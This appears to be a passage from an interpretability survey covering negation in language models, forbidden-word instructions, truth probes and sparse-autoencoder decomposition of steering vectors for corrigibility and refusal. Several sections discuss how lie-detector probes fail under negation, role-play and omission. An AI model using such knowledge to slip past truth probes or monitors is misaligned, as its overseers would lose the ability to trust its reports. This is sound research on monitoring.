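$D_{\text{plain}}$ is usually well below zero because the model strongly prefers the original answer when there is no negation. The model gets the negated question right only if the shift is large enough to bring the sum above zero. Zhou and colleagues reduced the support for the original answer by disabling late attention, and Yoon and colleagues enlarged the shift by amplifying neurons. Both interventions should raise the sum, and both helped, so neither result shows that the other diagnosis is wrong. The favourite answers are a separate problem that does not appear in Zhou and colleagues' work. A model that leans towards "Paris" under negation will do badly on "What is not the capital of France?" even with a strong correction.

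The disagreement about construction is more substantial. In Zhou and colleagues' sense, a representation of "not Y" has to depend on Y, as "solid" depends on "gas", but the favourite answers hardly depend on Y. Gemma seems to keep the category, push down the original answer and fall back on a usual choice, which is closer to suppression than to construction.

The prompts are probably the main reason for the difference. "Not a gas" leaves solids and liquids, which are familiar concepts with their own words, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves almost everything, and the network has no ready concept to construct. The models may also matter. Both studies included Llama 3.1-8B, but Zhou and colleagues used the base version, while Yoon and colleagues used the version trained as an assistant and got most of their detailed results from Gemma. Neither group tried its methods on the other's prompts,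 so the two explanations are hard to separate.

A third study, *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), adds only a little. It used 12,000 pairs of sentences to study GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and found that the attention heads with the most influence on negation were in layers 4 to 6, again around the middle of the network. However, removing those heads had opposite effects on the study's own sentences and on an outside test set, where the change was also tiny. The study's score is also hard to interpret because it counts a drop in a word's probability after a negation as a failure, although a drop seems right for "France" after "Paris is not the capital of".

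### Telling a model not to mention something

An instruction such as "do not mention sheep" restricts what the model may write, while a negated question concerns what is true. The instruction also puts the forbidden word into the prompt. Trying not to think of a white bear can make people think of one, and several researchers have looked for a similar rebound in language models.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, reported that they had found one. They gave nine open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, 5,000 prompts made of a topic, an instruction not to mention some word and up to 1,024 tokens of filler text. They then measured the probability $p$ that the forbidden word would come next, compared with a baseline:

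$$\text{rebound} = \log_2 p(\text{word}) - \text{average of } \log_2 p(\text{word}) \text{ after the longest fillers}$$

In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the instruction than at baseline, most of all when the filler covered a related subject.

This is weak evidence for a rebound, because the baseline prompts contain the same instruction further back. The result shows that the forbidden word is more probable shortly after the instruction than long after it. Mentioning sheep without forbidding the word might well have the same effect, since language models tend to repeat recent words. The researchers also made prompts without the instruction, but those leave out the forbidden word too, so they can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from that of naming it.

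They disabled Llama-3-8B's thousand or so attention heads one at a time and found that 15 to 20 of them accounted for at least 80% of the effect. The heads that most strongly lowered the forbidden word's probability were around layers 8 to 13, and those that most strongly raised it were in layers 12 to 17. Zhou and colleagues found their shortcut near layer 17 in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the same heads may be responsible for both the effect and the shortcut, although nobody has checked.

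In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" alone, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. Probes trained to detect each concept generally gave the highest scores when the prompt asked for it, somewhat lower scores when the prompt forbade it, and much lower scores when the prompt didn't mention it. This isn't a true rebound, in which the forbidden concept would score highest.

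The ban also worked on the output text, which named the concept in 48% of cases when the prompt asked for it, 10% when the prompt didn't mention it and none when the prompt forbade it. The last figure may be too low, because the researchers excluded outputs that broke the ban from their analyses of forbidden concepts. Outputs produced under the ban were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than outputs from prompts that didn't mention it. When self-harm was forbidden, for example, the models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

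Part of the internal result is almost automatic, because the probe for "white bear" read the positions of the forbidden words themselves in one version of the test and an average that included them in another. When the probe read only the last position, the extra signal peaked in the first few layers and then faded, whereas it stayed high when the prompt asked for the concept. The signal also appeared when the prompt described the animal without naming it, but understanding the description requires some representation of what it describes.

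To avoid this problem, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models, up to Opus 4.1, to write a particular sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured how far the activations at the positions of the written sentence aligned with a direction for aquariums. The sentence had nothing to do with aquariums, so the measurement could not simply pick up the word in the prompt.

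In all the models tested, the alignment was weaker with "don't think about" than with "think about", but still above baseline. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads probably copy a little of everything from earlier in the text, and that the instruction changes how much of the named word they copy. The activity that remains with "don't think about" would then come from mentioning the word at all. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model might be monitoring itself for forbidden thoughts, but their evidence is correlational, and Lindsey's explanation doesn't require such monitoring.

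### What a positive-only dictionary would show

Construction is the easier mechanism to see with a positive-only dictionary because it makes additional latents active. Zhou and colleagues found some of these latents with a sparse autoencoder. One promoted "Windows" and ".exe" when the prompt asked for operating systems that are not open source, and another promoted "metal" and "silver" when it asked for things that are not gases at room temperature. The researchers inspected about 50 latents for each of some 20 prompts and found only 13 such latents, spread across 8 prompts. For the other prompts, either the latents made no sense or the effect lay in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

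Suppression removes latents from the list, so detecting it requires comparing the two prompts. Zhou and colleagues scored each latent by its contribution to $D$ on the negated prompt minus its contribution on the affirmative prompt. A "dog" latent that contributes 2 only on the negated prompt scores $2 - 0 = 2$. A "frog" latent that contributes −2 only on the affirmative prompt also scores $0 - (-2) = 2$. A list made from the negated prompt alone would include only the "dog" latent.

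If the model retrieves "Madrid" more weakly, as Yoon and colleagues describe, the latent for "Madrid" might never become active. A search for whatever switched it off would then find nothing, because the cause is an attention head that took less information from "Spain".

When a prompt forbids a word, the word's latent would probably stay active at a reduced value, although none of these studies tested this with a dictionary. The list of active latents would then include "aquariums" after either of Lindsey's instructions, and a reader would have to compare the values to tell "think about" from "don't think about".

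## What does negation do to probes that read truth from activations?

A truth probe trained only on statements without "not" often scores true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Training on both affirmative and negated statements largely solves this for simple facts. Even then, a negative score doesn't show whether the model represents a statement as false or has no information about it.

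### How to train a truth probe

Researchers start with statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". They run each through the model and record the activation at the full stop, because the activation there can depend on the whole sentence. The simplest probe uses the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements as its direction $\theta$.

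The score of a new statement is $\theta^\top (h - \mu)$, where $\theta$ is the probe's direction, $h$ is the statement's activation and $\mu$ is the average activation. A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". Other methods, such as logistic regression, choose the direction differently, but the sign of the score means the same thing. Unlike a latent in a positive-only dictionary, this score can go below zero, so truth probes are a good test of what a sign alone can represent.

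In an early test, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an existing truth probe for LLaMA-30B, using small neural networks instead of a linear probe. After training on other topics, the probes labelled 81–83% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37–41% of their negations. Adding the affirmative versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to only 53–60%.

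Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some property that coincides with truth in the training data, and one of their suggestions was "true and contains no negation". But a probe for that property would classify every negated statement as false and get about half of them right. Accuracy below 50% on negated statements suggests a property whose correlation with truth reverses when "not" is added.

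They also tested contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It takes pairs made of a statement and its negation, and looks for a probe whose two outputs add up to 1 and lie far from 0.5. A probe that detects truth meets both conditions, but so does one that detects whether a statement is negated. In one layer the average output was 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones, and the probe classified truth with 57% accuracy. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, later controlled for this by replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in the models that had separated harmful from harmless statements well, so in those models the separation probably depended on more than an extra word.

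In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed that close association between words could correlate with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. "Paris" and "France", for example, are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction and their negations in the opposite direction. The two directions became roughly perpendicular in deeper layers, then aligned in still later ones.

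If this explanation is right, training probes on statements together with their negations should help, and it did. The resulting direction also had more influence on the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark added a direction learned from affirmative city statements to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false Spanish translations, which moved the model's answers 77% of the way from those it gave for false statements to those it gave for true ones. Including negated city statements in the training data raised this to 85%.

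### One direction for truth and one for truth times polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a formula. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let $p$, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for statements of that topic and polarity. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does the same for affirmative statements, but it runs the opposite way when the statement is negated. The product $\tau p$ is the truth value of the sentence with any "not" deleted, which fits the idea of close association.

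If $t_G = (1, 0)$, $t_P = (0, 2)$ and $\mu = 0$, half the difference between the average activations for true and false affirmative statements is $t_A = t_G + t_P = (1, 2)$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore multiplies the first number in an activation by 1 and the second by 2.

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ | Activation | Score along $t_A$ | Score along $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
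| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | +1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe gets both negated statements wrong, and does so with some confidence. In general, its score for a true negated statement is

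$$(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

The probe therefore swaps true and false if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, performs at chance if they are equally long, and works if $t_G$ is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the $t_P$ terms in the averages, leaving $t_G$.

The formula's main claim is that the same $t_G$ and $t_P$ work across topics. A single topic can't test this, because the formula has four vectors to adjust (two values of $\mu$, plus $t_G$ and $t_P$) and would fit any four averages. The evidence across topics is good. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on five topics, including cities, chemical symbols and inventors, and it averaged 94% accuracy on an unseen sixth. Ordinary logistic regression did equally well on the same balanced data, so the data seem to matter more than the method. On statements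 joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data, their classifier reached 75% and logistic regression 70%.

The sign of a score also depends on where zero is. The formula sets zero at the average for one topic and one polarity, so using it requires knowing both for each statement. The full classifier uses another learned direction to detect whether a statement is negated and shift the threshold.

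### Layer, model and training all matter

Later studies differ on how general the reversal is. Most report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance and 0 means a complete reversal.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10, but worked well on them from the middle layers onwards. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ about 10%. The shares were about equal at layer 12, and in later layers $t_G$ explained more. The formula predicts this pattern. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-direction picture describes a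 stage in the model's processing. Bürger and colleagues had found it in several models, but had tested each at only one layer, layer 12 for the closely related LLaMA3-8B.

The stage seems to last longer in some models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, about halfway through the network. There, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on new affirmative facts but 0.08 on negated ones, where $t_G$ reached 0.95.

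Model capability may also affect whether probes transfer to negated statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on affirmative statements transferred to negated ones on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. They also probed each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so some of the failures in that model may come from the choice of layer.

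A third possibility is that training a model as an assistant strengthens $t_G$. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with versions fine-tuned on example answers, reading activations about two thirds of the way through each network. It reports d′, the number of standard deviations by which true statements score higher than false ones, which is negative when false statements score higher. On negated statements about geography, a probe trained on simple statements had a d′ of −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in the Apertus base model. After fine-tuning, the figures were +0.69 and +3.05. Other probes could tell all the true negated statements from the false ones in the base models, so the information was already there. Poulis and colleagues tested only models trained as assistants, so the recovery they found in the middle layers may not hold for base models.

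### How well truth probes work now

On simple facts, the reversal is nearly solved as long as the training data include negations. *Social Priors* (2026) applies Bürger and colleagues' method to Qwen3-32B, using training statements about cities and Spanish translations. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 1.0 among affirmative statements and 1.0 among negated ones. It then scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on new statements in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model.

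The probe is less reliable on individual statements than those figures suggest. It typically identified only half of the true statements when its threshold was set so that just 1% of false ones were classified as true.

Accuracy also drops when checking a statement takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the same task with two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on the longer lists, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present but along a different direction from the one that worked for the easier task. Arithmetic with two or three operations caused similar failures. Putting "Is the following correct?" in front of a simple fact also changed the truth direction, which was almost at right angles to the one found without the question.

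Probes can also miss falsehoods when a model is role-playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested did not reliably flag the falsehoods. Even a probe that reliably flagged false statements would not detect when a model misleads people by leaving something out.

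### "False" and "not true"

A probe with one score treats every statement that isn't true as false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) separates false statements from those that are neither true nor false. A statement is true for a model if what the model learned in training supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither if both lack enough support. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a statement with support of 0.1 is false if its negation has support of 0.9, while a statement is neither true nor false if it and its negation each have support of 0.5.

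They made statements of the third kind by inventing names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The usual two-way probes often labelled the invented statements true or false with confidence, even with an added procedure that allowed a "neither" label in unclear cases. Probes trained on all three classes did much better.

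So something in the activations marks these statements as different, but it may not be a general signal for missing knowledge. The invented names are unfamiliar by design, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that respond to unknown names. A probe that detected unfamiliar names would do well on this test but could still fail when the model knows a city but lacks one particular fact about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for missing knowledge.

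They also report that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, and conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. Their method makes this hard to judge, because each direction separates one class of statements (true, false or invented) from the other two. If true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3), then true and false are exact opposites around zero. But the difference of means is (1.5, −1.5) between true statements and the rest, and (−1.5, −1.5) between false statements and the rest. These two directions are at right angles only because both point away from the invented statements. Their probes don't use differences of means, but the same effect could arise.

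### What a negative score leaves open

A linear probe gives a score to any activation, whether or not the input resembles its training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that two-way probes gave confident labels even to "the", "city" and "of" at the start of a sentence, before the sentence had made a claim. So a score of −2 could mean that the model represents the statement as false, that it has no information either way, or that the probe's direction doesn't track truth for that input. A score near zero is also ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may not work on that kind of statement.

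Also scoring the negated sentence can help with the first two cases. If the model represents "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, a good probe should give "The city of Bissau is not in Congo" a positive score. Negating the sentence about Staakess produces another sentence the model has no information about, so we have no reason to expect the score to change sign. The comparison works only if the probe handles negation correctly, because a probe that tracks how closely Bissau and Congo are associated would tend to give both sentences about Bissau a negative score.

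## What does a positive-only dictionary do with a negative value?

A positive-only dictionary can't give a latent a value below zero, so it turns negative values into zero. It can still represent the opposite end of an axis, such as cold on an axis from cold to hot, if it has learned a separate latent for that direction. This limit causes the most trouble when researchers apply a dictionary to the difference between two activations, because a difference contains decreases as well as increases.

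### Three activation rules with the same constraint

In a sparse autoencoder, the function $\sigma$ turns each latent's total (its weighted inputs plus an offset) into the latent's value. The usual choices for $\sigma$ are called ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, and Zhu and colleagues derived all three from one problem. Given an activation $x$, the task is to find values $f_i$ that rebuild it accurately while keeping few latents active:

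$$\text{minimise} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda R(f), \quad \text{with every } f_i \ge 0$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation, $R$ is a penalty for active latents and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Solving this properly takes many steps, each of which improves the reconstruction and then corrects the values for the penalty. Zhu and colleagues took a single step, starting with every latent at zero. Improving the reconstruction gives latent $i$ the value $u_i = d_i^\top (x - b_d)$, where $d_i$ is its direction and $b_d$ is the dictionary's constant offset. The correction then replaces $u_i$ with the allowed value $f_i$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(f_i - u_i)^2$ plus the penalty. If training can adjust the weights and offsets in the formula for $u_i$, this one step is the encoder of a sparse autoencoder.

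The form of the penalty determines the rule:

- If the penalty is $\lambda f_i$, the best value is $u_i - \lambda$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. This is a ReLU with a shift, which the learned offset can absorb.
- If the penalty is a flat charge of $\lambda$ for any active latent, keeping $u_i$ costs $\lambda$ and dropping it costs $u_i^2/2$. Keeping it pays only if $u_i$ is at least $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, which is the JumpReLU rule.
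- If there is no charge but at most $k$ latents may be active, the best choice is to keep the $k$ largest totals. This is TopK.

The table applies the rules to four totals, with $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 2$. The rule in the last row keeps the two totals with the largest absolute values.

| Rule | Total 5 | Total 2 | Total 0.5 | Total −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
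| TopK | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK without the constraint | 5 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The requirement $f_i \ge 0$ changes the −3 to zero, the nearest allowed value. The penalty for active latents would not do this by itself, because with a flat penalty, keeping −3 would add 1 to the loss and dropping it would add 4.5. Sparsity and non-negativity are therefore separate choices, and signed dictionaries are sparse but allow negative values.

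### Reasons for the constraint

Many concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, can be present in a text or absent from it, but it is hard to say what a negative amount of them would be. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, describes non-negativity as a common but non-essential choice, which reflects the idea that each component should contribute in one direction. A latent that can't go negative is also easier to label, since researchers need to explain only one set of example texts.

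An older argument for allowing only positive values comes from image analysis. *Learning the Parts of Objects by Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) broke photographs of faces down into components that could only be added together. The components looked like parts of faces, such as eyes, noses and mouths. Methods that allowed subtraction produced ghostly whole faces, whose light and dark areas cancelled when combined. The argument applies only partly to language models, because Lee and Seung required both the components and their amounts to be non-negative. The directions in a sparse autoencoder can contain negative numbers, so two active latents can still cancel each other.

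*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) added combinations of latent directions to language model activations and measured how often this disturbed the latents that were already active. In dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, combinations with positive amounts caused most of the disturbance, mainly in early and middle layers, while negative or mixed amounts caused little. The paper suggests that meaning in these dictionaries lies mostly on the positive side of each direction. However, its results differed between models, and they measure how a positive-only dictionary responds rather than how the network uses the direction.

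### Storing one axis as two latents

The constraint costs less than it seems to, because a dictionary can use two latents for one axis. If $a$ is the projection onto a direction $d$, then

$$a\,d = \max(a, 0)\,d + \max(-a, 0)\,(-d)$$

A dictionary with one latent for $d$ and another for $-d$ can represent both positive and negative values of $a$. Zhu and colleagues object that this splits one concept into two redundant latents, and that a dictionary that learns only one of them cannot represent values of the opposite sign.

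Dorrell worked out when a pair of latents is the best solution for data that vary along a single line. If more than half of the data are at one extreme, a positive-only dictionary with a very light penalty needs one latent. Otherwise it needs two, pointing in opposite directions, but never more. Mentions of the bridge need only one latent, because most texts are at zero and the rest are on one side. Temperature would need two, because most texts are in the middle, with hot ones on one side and cold ones on the other.

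Real dictionaries contain such pairs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, mostly in Gemma Scope, an open collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2. For each latent, they looked for a partner with nearly opposite weights in both the encoder and the decoder, and scored the match from the two cosine similarities, with 1 for an exact opposite. Most latents active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. One pair together closely tracked the model's uncertainty about the next word, so looking at either latent alone would show only part of that quantity.

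*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had already reported pairs of opposing latents in GPT-2 Small. The rarer latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable, and the paper conjectured that the pairs came from a failure of training. Sun and colleagues have better evidence, which shows that the frequent latents, at least, reflect something in the activations. When they removed the part of the activations that the frequent latents describe and trained a new dictionary on the rest, it learned almost no frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer latents did not have this effect.

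Opposite directions don't always stand for opposite concepts, though, and what they stand for can change from text to text. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other, then used a language model to classify which of the two the result resembled. The classification was uncertain in 4% of cases when the language model was given examples from the same text, and in 71% when the examples came from other texts.

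The pairs also occur mainly among frequent latents. Rarer latents tend to score much lower, either because their concepts have only one side or because the dictionary never learned the other. A toy experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) illustrates the second possibility. The network represented about ten known features, some of them in pairs with opposite directions. For one such pair, the dictionary learned a single latent, which was active on every sample that contained the first feature and on none that contained the second. Because the latent's direction was almost exactly opposite to the second feature's (a cosine similarity of about −0.9997), a comparison that ignores the sign would count both features as found.

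### What happens to a value of −3

Suppose an activation is $-3d$, where $d$ is a direction of length 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each latent's total be the activation's projection onto that latent's direction, with no offset or threshold.

The latent for $d$ has a total of −3, so its value is 0. If the dictionary has learned a latent for $-d$, that latent has a value of 3 and no information is lost. A third latent stands for some other concept, and its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with $d$. Its total is $-3 \times -0.82 = 2.46$, so it becomes active too, even though its concept isn't present.

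If the dictionary has no latent for $-d$, the third latent may be the only one active. The list of active latents would then omit the decrease in one concept and show an increase in another. This mistake is hard to detect from the reconstruction error, because the third latent alone can account for 67% of the activation's squared length ($0.82^2$). The encoder doesn't correct it either, because it computes each latent's total without subtracting what other latents already explain.

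### A steering vector for corrigibility

The figure of −0.82 comes from a real dictionary. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) examined a direction for steering a model towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They built this steering vector from multiple-choice questions about whether an AI would agree to changes in how it works. In one, the AI is told that it will be less helpful to users on the free tier and asked whether it consents.

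The steering vector is the average difference, across questions, between the activations of Gemma 2 2B after the corrigible answer and after the other answer. The model was the version trained as an assistant. The vector worked best at layer 14, where a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents was applied.

They also ran the dictionary on the two kinds of prompt separately. Of the latents active on either kind, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, which contain the non-corrigible answer. The steering vector should lower these latents, but when the dictionary decomposes the vector directly, it can only assign them zero, as if they were unrelated to corrigibility.

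The main example is latent 14004. It was strongly active on negative prompts and not on positive ones, so the vector has a large negative projection onto its direction, but the decomposition gave it a value of 0.00. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of latent 14004, and the decomposition listed it as active. The vector is more naturally read as removing the concept behind latent 14004, but someone reading the list would conclude that it adds the concept behind latent 3517.

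The 51.2% is less informative than it sounds because it depends on which answers are labelled positive, and swapping the labels would change it to about 48.8%. Tiny differences also count as much as large ones, so noise alone would give about 50%. Mayne and colleagues therefore also examined the 100 latents with the largest differences for each of seven behaviours, including corrigibility. Between 44 (for survival instinct) and 58 (for corrigibility) of the 100 were more active on the negative prompts, so decreases also occur among the largest differences. They did not test how much the decreases contribute to the change in behaviour.

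In this case the negative values also come from the subtraction. If a latent is 4 on the negative prompt and 1 on the positive one, the difference is −3, although neither activation contains a negative amount of anything. The failure on steering vectors would therefore occur even if every concept in the network were one-sided.

Mayne and colleagues also doubt that a steering vector has one correct description. Suppose a dictionary has latents for both $d$ and $-d$, and a researcher adds 3 along $d$. The effect on the latents depends on the activation's starting value:

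| Value along $d$, before and after | Latent for $d$ | Latent for $-d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 4 | rises from 1 to 4 | stays at 0 |
| −5, then −2 | stays at 0 | falls from 5 to 2 |
| −1, then 2 | rises from 0 to 2 | falls from 1 to 0 |

The same vector adds one concept in the first row and removes another in the second. If the network represents the two ends as separate features, their effects on its behaviour could also differ, but Mayne and colleagues left that question for later work.

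### Zero is not always the neutral point

The decomposition had another fault, unrelated to signs. Mayne and colleagues gave the dictionary an all-zero vector, which contains no information. The table lists the most active latents for that vector and for the corrigibility vector.

| Rank | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | latent 4888: 95.04 | latent 4888: 89.06 |
| 2 | latent 15603: 36.34 | latent 15603: 35.94 |
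| 3 | latent 12695: 22.64 | latent 7589: 19.80 |
| 4 | latent 7589: 18.89 | latent 15471: 11.84 |
| 5 | latent 2350: 11.35 | latent 2350: 10.74 |

Four of the five latents are the same, with similar values. Latents 4888 and 15603 were also among the top latents for the other six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. A researcher who interpreted these lists literally would conclude that corrigibility, refusal and sycophancy have nearly the same components.

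The cause is the encoder's offset. Activations contain a large component that is present regardless of the text, and it is strongly negative along the encoder's direction for latent 4888. During training, the dictionary learned an offset of 86.20 for this latent, which brings its total back to about zero on ordinary text. The zero vector lacks this component, so almost nothing balances the offset and the latent becomes very active. (By the formula, the latent's value should equal the offset exactly, but the paper's two figures differ by about 3.) A steering vector also lacks the component, because subtracting one activation from another cancels whatever they share.

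Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, but scaling them up before decomposing them doesn't help. The corrigibility vector raises latent 4888 by about 6 compared with the zero vector, so a vector ten times as long would raise it by about 60, to nearly 150, whereas it would stay near zero on ordinary text.

For latent 4888, then, a projection of zero is an extreme value, and a large negative projection is normal. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the same point about steering. Common methods assume that the zero vector means "this behaviour is absent", and the paper finds no justification for that. It measures the amount of a behaviour from a chosen reference activation $v_0$ instead. For an activation $v$ and a direction $r$ of length 1, the amount is

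$$\alpha = r^\top (v - v_0)$$

Whether a value is negative depends on the reference point it is measured from. Suppose the average projection onto a refusal direction is −40 for harmless requests and −20 for harmful ones, and a new request gives −32. The amount of refusal in the new request is −32 measured from the zero vector, +8 from the average harmless request, and −12 from the average harmful one. According to the paper, choosing a sensible reference point gave more predictable control over refusal and stopped some models from producing nonsense when steered.

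Training sets the reference point of a positive-only dictionary. Dorrell shows that with a very light penalty, the best offset $b_d$ is a kind of median of the activations, so each latent measures a departure from what is typical. Suppose a feature is nearly always present, and the model's projection onto its direction $d$ is 5 on 90% of inputs and 2 on the rest. The median is 5, so in Dorrell's one-dimensional case the dictionary would need only one latent, pointing along $-d$, with a value of about 3 on the unusual inputs. That latent would be active when the feature is partly lost and inactive when it is at its usual level. The theory doesn't settle whether this happens in real dictionaries, which have thousands of overlapping directions.

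### Decomposing both sides before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues propose a remedy. Instead of decomposing the difference between two activations, researchers can decompose each activation and subtract the results:

$$\Delta_i = \text{mean } f_i(\text{positive prompts}) - \text{mean } f_i(\text{negative prompts})$$

The dictionary then receives only ordinary activations, so its offsets work as intended. Each latent's value is still zero or more, but the difference between its values on the two sides can be negative. The difference would be negative for latent 14004 and near zero for latent 3517, which was rarely active on either side. The drawback is that two reconstructions introduce two sets of errors. Mayne and colleagues did not try the method, and said that the resulting vector could count as an explanation of the original only if it steered the model in the same way.

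*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, applied the same subtraction to refusal in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. With a dictionary trained on chat conversations, the three largest differences were easy to interpret. Two latents, at +1.55 and +0.92, were active at the end of harmful requests. The third, at −0.79, was active at the end of harmless ones, and direct decomposition could not have given it a negative value. With an otherwise identical dictionary trained on general text, the top latents were harder to connect to refusal, and it took more than 32 of them to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did. Subtracting afterwards therefore helps only if the dictionary has learned the relevant concepts. The post tested steering only with individual latents on the harmful side, so the role of the negative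 one is still unknown.

Further evidence suggests that the negative half of such a list is less useful for steering. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) computed the same differences for nine targets, such as praise, anger and conspiracy theories. They kept the latents with the largest differences and calculated a steering vector that should produce those changes. A language model rated the steered texts from 0 to 1 for coherence and for how well they met the target, and the two ratings were multiplied to give a score. The method averaged 0.47 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary difference of means, and 0.40 compared with 0.27 on the 9-billion-parameter version.

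These results use only the positive differences. In earlier trials, Soo and colleagues found that including negative ones often made steering worse. For praise, the positive latents mostly concerned encouragement, admiration and good wishes, while the negative ones covered criticism, crime, sarcasm, fatigue and possessive pronouns. Their explanation is that examples of a concept resemble each other, but non-examples can be almost anything, so suppressing the latents for all of them interferes with ordinary writing.

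The finding supports the view that many concepts are one-sided, but it has two weaknesses. First, the negative list depends heavily on the comparison texts. For conspiracy theories, these included a remark about the weather forecast, and a latent for weather descriptions appeared on the negative list. Second, Soo and colleagues discarded every latent active on more than 1% of tokens. This would exclude all the frequent latents that Sun and colleagues found in opposite pairs, so the test left out the axes most likely to have two real ends.

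Comparing latents across two sets of examples has since become routine, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) makes it the first step of its steering procedure. The positive-only constraint applies only to the encoder's outputs, so researchers can still steer by subtracting a latent's direction.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead train a small dictionary on differences between activations. To get these differences, they match each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and subtract. The decoder has no offset, so it rebuilds every difference from the learned directions alone. When they decomposed a vector for unsafe responses, some of the directions concerned rejecting requests, and removing those from the vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

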